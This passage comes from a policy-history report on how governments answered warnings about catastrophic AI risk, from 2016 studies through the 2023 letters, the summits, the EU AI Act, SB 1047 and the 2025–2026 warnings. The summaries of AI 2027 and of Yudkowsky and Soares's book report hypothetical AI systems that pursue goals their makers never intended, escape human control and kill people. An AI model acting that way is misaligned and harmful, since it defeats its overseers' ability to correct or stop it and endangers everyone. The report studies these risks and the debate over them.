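The third study, which Schiff ran with Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, was an experiment. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes how they worked with a non-partisan AI think tank in late 2021 to email all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States. Each legislator received one of six messages, chosen at random, with an invitation to a webinar on AI that December. Some messages told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, or the growing competition with China. Others offered expert information with a fact sheet. The control group got only basic facts about the think tank.

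The Schiffs counted legislators as engaged if they clicked on the material, signed up for the webinar or attended it. Stories raised engagement by 30% compared with the basic message, and neutral expert information worked about equally well. Among legislators of both parties, messages about social and ethical effects did as well as those about the economy and foreign rivals. Legislators engaged much more if their legislature had more staff and longer sessions, or if their state had not yet passed a law on AI.

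Because the experiment assigned messages at random, the difference between stories and basic facts is good evidence of cause and effect, which the study of Twitter could not offer. But clicking a link is only a sign of curiosity, and the experiment did not track whether anyone later sponsored a bill or voted differently. It also did not test a story about human extinction. The most relevant result for scientists with a warning is that a true story about one man drew as much interest as a fact sheet, and that interest did not depend on party. Schiff, in *How new issues become polarized*, also describes early AI policymaking in the United States as apparently bipartisan, and asks whether it would stay so.

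### Weak evidence or no ministry

Catastrophic risk may have stayed low on government agendas because the evidence for it was thin. In 2016 the best-known AI systems could beat a champion at Go but not hold a sensible conversation. Bostrom's case rested on reasoning about future machines, and examples of software pursuing the wrong goal came mostly from simple games. Leading professional societies told the White House that the danger was remote. A cautious official could have decided in good faith to spend the money on something else.

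Experts were more worried than those societies implied. In 2016 Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading AI conferences. Their median forecast was an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years. The median respondent also gave a 5% probability to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Only about a fifth of those invited replied, and nobody can check the 5% estimate against past cases. But governments prepare for pandemics and reactor accidents that they consider less than 5% likely in any given decade.

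Strong evidence did not guarantee federal action either. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The press covered the study widely, and companies improved their products. Yet Schiff found few such cases in the federal documents of the following years. If measured harm to identifiable people had so little effect on national strategy, better evidence about a hypothetical danger might not have had much effect either.

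The alternative explanation is that no ministry was responsible for dealing with the warning about superintelligence. Lemke and colleagues analysed 6,421 statements about AI by politicians, interest groups, experts and officials in Germany between 2017 and 2019. In newspapers, the health ministry linked AI only to health, the transport ministry only to transport, and the justice ministry mostly to civil rights. Actors across the political system mainly treated AI as a matter of technology and innovation. The governing coalition had left each ministry to handle its own digital questions, although the Liberals and the Greens wanted one ministry to coordinate them.

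The German evidence has a weakness on this point because Lemke and colleagues sorted every statement into a standard list of policy fields, such as health, labour and defence, with no category for human extinction. Their method could show that each ministry kept to its own field, but it could not detect mentions of a danger outside all of them. The ministries' statements also came from a sample of only 281 newspaper articles.

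Schiff found something similar in Washington, where agencies turned broad ethical aims into the tasks they already had. Road safety officials could deal with crashes of self-driving cars, and the armed forces with soldiers' trust in their weapons. He also suggested that some ethical concerns did not become policy because the remedies went further than American officials would accept, and others because there was no technical method for addressing them. Both reasons apply even more to superintelligence. In 2016 nobody knew how to test whether a powerful system would obey its makers, so an official who took the warning seriously had little to propose. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2016) set out considerations that long-term policy should weigh, which were useful for philosophical work but could not be introduced as a bill.

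Governments create new offices when a danger alarms them enough, as the United States did for pollution in 1970, so the lack of a responsible ministry was partly a result of low concern. Weak evidence is enough to explain why nobody regulated general AI in 2016, but it explains less well why the subject almost disappeared from American strategy papers over the next four years, while the technology was improving quickly. An agency assigned to watch for the milestones discussed in the 2016 report would probably have kept the government's attention on the subject.

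Britain came closest to an exception. It had set up an Office for AI in 2018, and its universities housed two of the institutes that had studied the danger longest. In its national AI strategy of September 2021, the government said it took seriously the long-term risk of general AI whose goals conflict with human ones. It also promised to work with researchers on preventing catastrophe, but the strategy created no legal duties for companies.

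## 2023 and 2024: open letters, summits and a vetoed law

When the British government wrote in 2021 that it took the long-term risk of general AI seriously, hardly anyone outside the field had used a system that could hold a sensible conversation. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by the spring ministers and legislators could try the technology that experts were warning them about. Between March and May 2023, researchers and company heads issued three warnings that newspapers reported around the world. Governments responded faster than they had to any earlier warning about AI in general, but several of the responses had begun before the warnings, and ChatGPT alone would probably have prompted some of them.

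### Three warnings in ten weeks

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules, and independent auditors would check compliance. The letter's other requests included new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's most cited computer scientists. Elon Musk also signed, in the same month that he registered his own AI company, xAI.

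On 1 May 2023 *The New York Times* reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google. Hinton had worked for some fifty years on neural networks, the technique behind ChatGPT. He said he wanted to talk about AI's dangers without considering how this affected Google. He also said he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, but no longer did.

The last of the three warnings was a single sentence, published on 30 May by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. It declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signers, and notes that Meta's leaders had not signed. The organisers kept the statement short on purpose, and wrote in a preamble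 quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks.

The one-sentence statement on extinction risk proposed no remedy, so it was easy to sign. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had not joined a letter that would have stopped his next model, but he could endorse making extinction risk a priority. The statement also left each government to decide what that priority meant in practice.

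### What governments had already begun

Six months after its letter, the Future of Life Institute claimed a good deal of credit. Its *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) listed a stronger draft of the EU's AI law, hearings in Congress and emergency meetings at the White House. All of these came after the letter, but most also had earlier origins.

| Response | Date in 2023 | Warning just before it | Already under way |
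|---|---|---|---|
| The White House meets the heads of four AI companies | 4 May | News of Hinton's departure, 1 May | A "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" (October 2022) and a federal guide to managing AI risks (January 2023) |
| Britain announces an AI safety summit | 7 June | Extinction statement, 30 May | A government taskforce on large AI models (March); the prime minister's meeting with company heads (24 May) |
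| The European Parliament votes for duties on makers of large models | 14 June | All three | The 2021 proposal; a text on general-purpose AI from the member states (December 2022) |

Officials very likely began arranging the White House meeting before the news about Hinton, which came only three days earlier. In July, seven companies made several promises to the White House, including to have outsiders test their models before release. Anthony Aguirre, who organised the pause letter, called the promises "not nearly up to the task" in Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023).

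The warnings' influence is easier to see in President Joe Biden's executive order of 30 October. Most of it dealt with familiar subjects such as discrimination, fraud and workers' rights, but it also used a Cold War law on defence production to require companies to report the results of safety tests on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. That was probably more than any company had then used. Officials worried only about existing systems would have had little reason to set the threshold so high.

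The pause had little support in Washington. When a senator raised the letter at a Senate Armed Services hearing that spring, those present thought a pause unwise, according to *Even The Politicians Thought the Open Letter Made No Sense*, a report critical of the letter. Below the federal level, willingness to regulate was growing. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed officials in 2022 and 2023 and found that Republicans had moved towards majority support for regulation. ChatGPT's release, the letters and a year of news coverage all came between the two surveys, so the result cannot separate their effects.

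### How a British taskforce changed its purpose

Britain is the best place to look for an effect of the warnings, because its government changed course within weeks. On 13 March 2023, before the pause letter, the government announced a taskforce on foundation models, the large models that underlie products such as ChatGPT, in a review of foreign and defence policy. On 29 March it published its plan for regulating AI, promising to "avoid heavy-handed legislation which could stifle innovation" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023).

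Two weeks later Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI companies, published an essay in the *Financial Times* titled "We must slow down the race to God-like AI". Longreads (2023) quotes his fear of a force "beyond our control or understanding". He wanted companies to cooperate instead of racing and to spend more on alignment, research that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He also wanted legislators to question the heads of the laboratories under oath, and wanted an international research agency modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, according to Today in the Markets.

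The government did not immediately change its plans. On 24 April it gave the taskforce £100 million. Akin's *The United Kingdom announces that it will devote £100 million* (2023), a law firm's summary, describes models that would rival ChatGPT, build "sovereign" national capabilities and transform health care and education. At this point the taskforce was part of industrial policy, and safety was a quality its products were meant to have.

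On 24 May Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and the statement issued afterwards listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed. He announced the summit a week after the extinction statement. On 18 June he appointed Hogarth to chair the taskforce and report directly to him and the technology secretary. Safety research in preparation for the summit would now be a key focus of the taskforce, according to Computer Weekly's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to chair AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* (2023) adds that Hogarth agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them.

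The warnings therefore came after the money and the taskforce but before the change in their purpose. No document shows that the essay led to Hogarth's appointment, and he was already well known as co-author of an annual report on the state of AI. He still resembles Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs, who have a proposal ready when officials need one. Sunak was looking for something Britain could lead after leaving the EU, and neither the US nor the EU had yet taken the lead on AI safety. Hogarth did not get the CERN-style institution he wanted, and nobody in London questioned the heads of the AI laboratories under oath.

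### Bletchley

The summit met on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, had told a Washington audience that no single summit could change the world but that this one could "create an institutional framework". Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which said that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories included the United States and China, the two most important states for frontier AI.

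The declaration marked a large change from 2016, when American officials had concluded that such fears should have little effect on policy. It was also the closest governments came to a shared norm in these two years, although signatories agreed only that the danger was real and that states should cooperate on it. It set no specific rules that a signatory could break. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, which did not include China, and leading companies agreed that governments should help test new models before release. The agreement was voluntary, and Sunak had said a week earlier that Britain would not rush to regulate.

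The more durable result was the AI Safety Institute, which Sunak formed from the taskforce. It hired researchers who could test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. In late 2024 the institute and a new American counterpart tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. The British institute could examine only what companies chose to show it and had no power to stop a product. In May 2024, at a second summit, in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety plans and not to release a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they set themselves. The Labour government elected that July promised legislation on the most powerful models but had introduced no bill by the end of the year.

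Downs thought that institutions founded during a period of alarm usually survive it, and the institute outlasted both Sunak's government and the alarm of 2023. When leaders next met, in Paris in February 2025, the agenda had largely shifted from safety to investment.

### General-purpose models enter the AI Act

Biden acted by executive order, while the European Union legislated duties for the makers of frontier models. The Commission's original proposal did not clearly cover models with many uses. Member states began discussing the gap in late 2021, and the Future of Life Institute lobbied them to close it. In December 2022 they agreed on a text that would extend some duties for high-risk systems to general-purpose ones, leaving the details for later. They had done most of that work before ChatGPT came out.

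In mid-March 2023, about a week before the pause letter, the European Parliament's two lead negotiators circulated proposed duties for the makers of general-purpose systems. On 17 April they and ten colleagues answered the letter. They rejected some of its more alarming statements but shared its central concern, and they promised rules for foundation models and called for a world summit on AI. In June the full Parliament voted 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions, for a text requiring developers to assess and reduce foreseeable risks.

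France, Germany and Italy nearly removed these duties in November. They wanted companies to follow codes of conduct instead, and two European developers, Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, were lobbying against binding rules. The compromise of December 2023 has two levels. Every maker of a general-purpose model must document it, respect copyright law and summarise its training data, with some exemptions for models that anyone may download. The maker of a model that poses "systemic risk" must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes systemic risk if training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. The act entered into force in August 2024, and the duties for general-purpose models applied a year later.

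The warnings probably affected this outcome at the margin. Without ChatGPT and the alarm that followed it, the member states might well have settled for the vague text of 2022. The higher level of duties, whose stated concerns include loss of control, looks like a response to the debate of 2023. But the alarm could only have this effect because a bill was already moving through the EU institutions, which was not the case in Washington.

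### No pause, a revoked order and a veto

The laboratories went on training larger models. MIT Technology Review's *Six months on from the pause letter* (2023) said of the pause, "Well, that didn't happen, obviously", and interviewed Max Tegmark about how the range of acceptable opinion on AI had shifted. According to Axios, the letter had made it normal to express deep fears about AI. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of Inflection AI, told Axios that by signing it, the signers had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade. Stuart Russell, a signer, was more hopeful. He compared governments to people who had been out of the office and had finally read an email announcing an alien landing. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who also signed, complained that there had been "lots of photo opportunities" and that "no new laws have passed".

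Marcus was right about the West, but China's rules on generative AI had taken effect that August. They required companies to submit chatbots for official review before offering them to the public, and Aguirre cited them as proof that governments could slow the release of AI. But Beijing's main purpose was to control political content, and it had published a draft only weeks after the pause letter, so the rules are weak evidence that the warnings had influence.

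Biden's order reached the stage of a binding rule because it had legal force for companies, but a president could revoke it alone. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal it, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending the reporting duty after less than 15 months.

In California, a bill based on warnings about AI catastrophe nearly became law. State senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced the bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and protect employees who reported dangers. They would have been liable if they failed to take reasonable care and a model then caused mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage. Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported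 the bill, and the Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

The state senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May, and the assembly passed it in August by about three to one. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when a smaller model might be just as dangerous. This is a fair point, but if gaps in coverage were his concern, he could have signed the bill and asked for more. Instead he asked a group of academics to advise him on new rules. One of them, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, had publicly opposed the bill.

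Voters seem to have had little influence on Newsom's veto. The AI Policy Institute's *Poll* reported strong majorities for regulation and for slowing development. The institute, which presses lawmakers to act on such majorities, conceded that AI was a less prominent political issue than others. Newsom risked less by disappointing poll respondents who wanted regulation than by angering the companies that paid a good part of the state's taxes.

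### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Days after the pause letter, Timnit Gebru, whose tests had exposed errors in facial analysis software, replied with her co-authors on a critical 2021 paper about language models. They wanted attention on harms already happening, such as biased systems and exploited workers, instead of a hypothetical future. The letter's footnotes had cited their paper first. A *Nature* editorial took the same side in June 2023, telling readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A House of Lords committee later called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The paper adds that the usual list of present harms also neglects AI's effects on people in poorer countries.

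One version of the claim is that people worry less about bias once they read about extinction. The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people in 2024, two in the United States and one in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about either catastrophic risks, present harms or the benefits of AI, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they differed in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

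Headlines about catastrophe raised fear of catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, but they did not consistently lower concern about present harms. In the first experiment, people who read them also rated AI as more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points. The result closest to showing distraction from present harms came from the second experiment, where ratings of how much those harms would matter fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the number of hypotheses tested, that result narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.051), and it did not recur in the third experiment, the largest. In every group, people thought present harms more likely than catastrophe.

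This is good evidence against distraction in people's own thinking. But it covers only one sitting and five headlines, and participants could give every danger a high score. Governments have limited staff and money, so they cannot prioritize every danger. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction and treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas leave documented harms less visible.

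The record of 2023 and 2024 only partly answers whether warnings about catastrophic risks distracted from AI's existing harms, and the answer differs by place. The case for distraction is strongest in Britain. More than 100 trade unions, civil rights groups and other organisations complained that the Bletchley summit, where places were limited, had shut out the people whom AI already affected. In February 2024 the government offered £10 million to help all its existing regulators deal with AI, a tenth of what it had given the taskforce. But the taskforce's money had been meant for building British models, so the turn to safety took it from industrial policy, not from work on discrimination. In California, Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but in the preceding month signed 17 bills on generative AI, many of them on narrower problems such as sexual deepfakes and election fakes. Biden's order and the EU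 act covered both kinds of danger.

Defenders of the warnings also reject the premise that an unlikely danger deserves no attention. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial, takes its title from the idea that the greater a possible disaster, the less evidence people should need before investigating it. This argument justifies investigation of the kind Britain's institute does, but it would not by itself justify a moratorium.

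Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that communication centred on extinction has not produced sustained mobilisation. They tested messages on 1,063 people, and the results supported emphasising closer harms such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental illness. All the researchers work for organisations that try to influence opinion or policy, but their conclusion goes against the interests of anyone who has invested in the extinction message.

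### Professors, politicians and the public

Academics led the newspaper debate on AI in Sweden, and politicians took little part. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, searched Swedish newspapers for opinion articles that mentioned AI between January 2000 and October 2023. They found 318 and kept the 74 that were actually about AI. Three academics from different disciplines divided up the articles and sorted each by whether its main argument concerned a short-term risk, a long-term or existential risk, or no risk.

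Academics wrote 31 of the articles, company staff 15, politicians 14 and non-governmental organisations 10. Academics and company staff wrote the other four together. Thirty-one articles dealt with short-term risks and 11 with long-term risks. No politician or computer scientist wrote about long-term risks, although computer scientists wrote more articles than people from any other discipline. One mathematician wrote four of the 11. Articles on short-term risks increased most after ChatGPT appeared, so warnings of extinction had not replaced discussion of present harms on the opinion pages.

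The numbers are small and contain errors. The published table credits politicians with 14 articles but classifies only 12, and three other columns have similar errors. Only one reader classified each article. One of the researchers had also co-written two of the articles, including one headlined, in translation, "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems", though a colleague classified those. Despite these faults, it is clear that politicians wrote little about risk, but this may not mean that professors set the agenda. Bruinsma and colleagues describe the Swedish parliament as relatively quiet on AI while the rules that would bind Sweden were being written in Brussels, where Swedish opinion pages can have had little influence.

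Researchers have also studied whether coverage changes what people want from government. In *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, Mitts and Raviv (2024) analysed American coverage of AI and ran an experiment within a nationally representative survey. They randomly varied the content and source of messages about racial bias in automated decisions, automation of jobs, and the social effects of language models. This design makes it possible to tell whether people respond to the argument or to whoever makes it, and whether support for regulation is dividing by party. In a profile of Raviv's work across several studies, the Columbia Data Science Institute reports that information from trusted, non-partisan sources can significantly change Americans' views on AI, while direct experience of working under an algorithm has little effect on their policy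 views. The experiment did not include extinction among its themes, so it does not test the warning that Hinton and the company heads gave.

### Whether companies warned in order to shape the rules

The heads of three leading AI companies signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI while their companies were selling the technology. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) asked in its headline whether this was a marketing ploy. Some critics thought the warning made the product more attractive to buyers by making it seem powerful. Others suspected regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to serve its own interests. Two weeks before the statement, Altman had suggested to a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license powerful models, and a large company can afford a licence more easily than a start-up can.

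The start-up investor Marc Andreessen compared the push for AI regulation to Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists supported the ban on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported it because they made money selling alcohol illegally. He likened people sincerely worried about AI to the Baptists and the heads of large AI companies to the bootleggers.

Lobbying records give this suspicion some support. *Time* magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had privately urged European officials in 2022 not to classify its general-purpose systems as high-risk. In May 2023, while OpenAI was proposing rules elsewhere, Altman said that the company might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act. He withdrew the remark within days.

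But the theory predicts that large companies will welcome binding rules that burden their smaller rivals, and they mostly did not. SB 1047 exempted every model that cost less than $100 million to train, which spared nearly all start-ups, and OpenAI and Google still opposed it. Meta, which had never signed the statement, also opposed the bill. Hinton left his job so that he could speak, and many of the signers were academics with no product to sell. The extinction argument also predates the companies' interest in it, as Bostrom published *Superintelligence* the year before OpenAI was founded.

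The evidence better supports a weaker charge. Companies willingly discussed the danger and made promises about it, but they resisted attempts to make the promises enforceable. Governments often accepted the promises, as in Washington in July 2023 and later at Bletchley and Seoul. Even so, a company's interest in a rule does not show that the danger is invented. Du Pont wanted a treaty on CFCs partly to bind its competitors, but CFCs were destroying the ozone layer.

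### Reporters and Congress

Some critics blamed the press for being too easy on lawmakers. Common Dreams' *Mainstream Media Gives Congress an Unearned Redemption Arc on AI* (2023), a commentary on a left-wing American news site, collected headlines such as *Wired*'s "Everyone Wants to Regulate AI. No One Can Agree How", from stories that portrayed Congress as willing to act but unable to keep up with the technology. *The New York Times* noted that Congress had taken more than 50 years to control railway prices. The commentary replied that nobody needs to understand a steam engine to set a fare. It also asked why European politicians, who were not computer scientists either, had managed to write a law.

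The commentary offered money as another explanation. In 2022 *The New York Times* found 97 members of Congress who held stock in companies that their committees could affect. One was Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat and vice-chair of the House AI caucus. Reporters praised him for taking evening classes on AI but did not mention that he had traded shares in Microsoft and Google's parent company. The commentary also criticized reporters for describing private sessions with company heads as a way of educating Congress, even though those heads had fought regulation of their industry.

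The complaint that ignorance was an excuse became more convincing with time. In 2023 the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, held nine closed forums with more than 150 experts, company heads and campaigners, and in December 2024 a bipartisan House task force published a report of more than 250 pages. By then Congress knew a good deal about AI. Shareholdings are a less convincing explanation, because Beyer himself introduced a bill in December 2023 that would have made developers of large models disclose how they trained and tested them. The bill never reached a vote, and that Congress ended in January 2025 without passing a general law on AI safety.

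## January 2025 to July 2026: more warnings, lower priority

In February 2025, three weeks after President Trump revoked his predecessor's AI order, Vice President JD Vance told world leaders in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Over the next year and a half, experts warned more often than in 2023 and made more specific demands. Most national governments concentrated on data centres, chips and exports. Two American states passed the only laws that came out of the warnings.

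### From "safety" to "action" to "impact"

Britain called its 2023 meeting the AI Safety Summit, and France called its own, in February 2025, the AI Action Summit. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the French mostly used "action" to mean getting people and companies to use AI. About 100 people attended the British summit at Bletchley, while more than 1,000 from over 100 countries attended the one in Paris. President Macron announced investment commitments of more than €109 billion. US Vice President JD Vance said he was there "to talk about AI opportunity" (Nover 2025, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*) and that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times 2025). Richards (2025), an executive at the US Chamber of Commerce, welcomed the speech as a much-needed change of approach.

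Sixty-one countries and regional blocs, including China, signed the closing declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain did not. American officials reportedly disliked its references to multilateral cooperation, diversity and the environment. Britain complained that the text was vague about global governance and contained too little on national security. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign because it found the declaration too weak, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity".

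Experts who had warned about AI also came to the Paris summit. A week earlier Yoshua Bengio had published the first *International AI Safety Report*, written with help from about a hundred experts, and he spent the summit speaking at side events. CSIS describes investors and safety researchers as attending almost two separate meetings. Days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The American institute also dropped "safety" from its name in June, but both institutes continued to test models.

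India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. It was the first in the series held in the Global South (Nolan, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). The declaration's seven themes included skills, access, energy efficiency and scientific discovery. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that it contained no concrete commitments and counted 86 countries and two international organisations as signatories. The total later reached 91, according to Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*. This time every G7 member signed, including the United States and Britain, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026).

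The American signature did not mean a change of policy. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the delegates that the United States would "totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He approved of the summits' move from "safety" to "action" to "impact", but suspected that the change was little more than cosmetic. He said too many international forums still had "a general atmosphere of fear".

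| Summit | Signatories | United States | China | Main subject of the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 29 | Signed | Signed | Serious and catastrophic risks |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 11 | Signed | Did not sign | Safety, innovation and inclusion |
| Paris, February 2025 | 61 | Did not sign | Signed | Inclusion and sustainability |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 91 | Signed | Signed | Growth and social good |

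The number of signatures on AI declarations grew quickly, but the signatories were mostly agreeing that AI should benefit people, which no government had disputed. The declarations after Seoul did not strengthen the Bletchley text's more specific expectation that states should cooperate against catastrophic harm.

### What the new warnings asked for

In April 2025 a small group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027*, a scenario told almost month by month. An American company uses AI agents to speed up its own research, each generation of models helps to build the next, and China steals one of the models. By late 2027 the systems far exceed human ability, and there are signs that they do not share their makers' goals. In one ending the leaders keep racing, and the AI eventually kills everyone. In the other they slow down and regain control, but a very small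 group ends up with enormous power. *AI 2027* is a forecast rather than a policy proposal, and the group has since revised its dates.

The scenario reached a high official unusually fast. In May Vance told Ross Douthat of *The New York Times* that he had read it. When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause as well. The American leaders in the scenario face the same dilemma, so he had evidently understood the warning, but it did not change what the administration did.

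Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares asked for far more in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published that September. They work at MIRI, the institute that had found the White House's 2016 report promising. They argue that developers grow a model through training rather than designing its goals, and that nobody can check what goals it ends up with. In their view, a superintelligent system made this way would pursue its own aims, and people would die as a side effect. They want a treaty to halt such work everywhere. Inspectors would monitor even small clusters of advanced chips, and states would be prepared to bomb a data centre that broke the rules.

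The book became a bestseller. Some reviewers shared much of its worry but not its certainty, and many of them expect developers to discover and correct failures in weaker systems first. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a correction that works on a system people can switch off may fail on the first system they cannot switch off, and that there would be no second attempt. Evidence from today's models cannot fully settle this, because the two sides disagree about whether those models are a good guide to more powerful ones.

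The other two warnings were short statements with many signatures. On 22 September 2025 Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel peace laureate, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly. It asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do or be used to do, and to enforce the agreement. *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025) lists more than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates, and 70 organisations as signatories at the launch. Ian Goodfellow, who in 2016 had asked the White House only for research money, also signed.

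Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* reported that senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the call, but the heads of the three companies did not. Prominent Chinese scientists also signed, and Global Call for AI Red Lines later listed Z.ai, a Chinese developer of large models, as a supporting organisation. The organisers offered examples of possible limits, such as keeping AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, but endorsed none of them. This made the call easy to join but left diplomats with no text to negotiate.

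The United States replied two days later, when Kratsios told the UN Security Council that his government rejected every attempt by international bodies at "centralized control and global governance of AI". The panellists at the side event where the organisers presented the call included officials from Finland, Singapore and India, but Axios (2025) noted that no American official spoke. Most of the campaign's aims depended on the United States, which had refused before anyone proposed a specific limit.

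A month later, on 22 October, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. About 800 people signed at first, and the total soon passed 100,000. They included Hinton, Bengio and Steve Wozniak, but also Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. No government adopted the proposed ban.

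The closest thing to an official response in Washington was a bill that senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed on 29 September 2025. It would have required the Energy Department to test advanced models for dangers including loss of control, and barred companies from releasing models that had not gone through the programme. It did not become law. The senators had worked on AI rules together since 2023, so the bill owed little to the book and the open letter. In July 2026 Nobel laureates meeting at the Vatican made a narrower request, for a treaty against "reckless integration" of AI in nuclear weapons operations (Clarke, 2026, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*).

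### The argument from China

The most effective objection to these proposals was that China would gain from them. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a model that competed with leading American ones at a lower cost, and several politicians called it a "Sputnik moment". Between April and June the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, sent a witness to three House hearings on AI, which covered DeepSeek, European and state regulation, and the government's own use of AI. The witness argued that American companies risked being squeezed between European rules and more than 1,000 state bills, and asked Congress for a moratorium on state regulation. R Street concluded from the DeepSeek hearing that winning an "AI Cold War" had become a top concern in Congress.

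The argument is serious against a rule that binds only American companies. If rival models are a few months behind, a long pause in one country could hand the lead to another without making anyone safer. The argument is much weaker against the Red Lines call, which asked for limits on every country at once. Supporters of such limits could also point out that China has backed international rules more openly than the United States has. But CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* explains China's position as a way to dilute American influence and win friends among developing countries, so China's speeches are weak evidence that it would accept inspectors in its data centres.

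Kratsios also argued that a focus on "speculative risks" protects established companies and keeps poorer countries out of the AI economy. Many governments do worry more about being left behind than about losing control of AI. But the claim about protecting large companies fits badly with how those companies were spending their money.

### The attempt to stop the states

On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's budget bill by 215 votes to 214. It contained a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterwards that she had not known about the clause and would have voted against the bill if she had.

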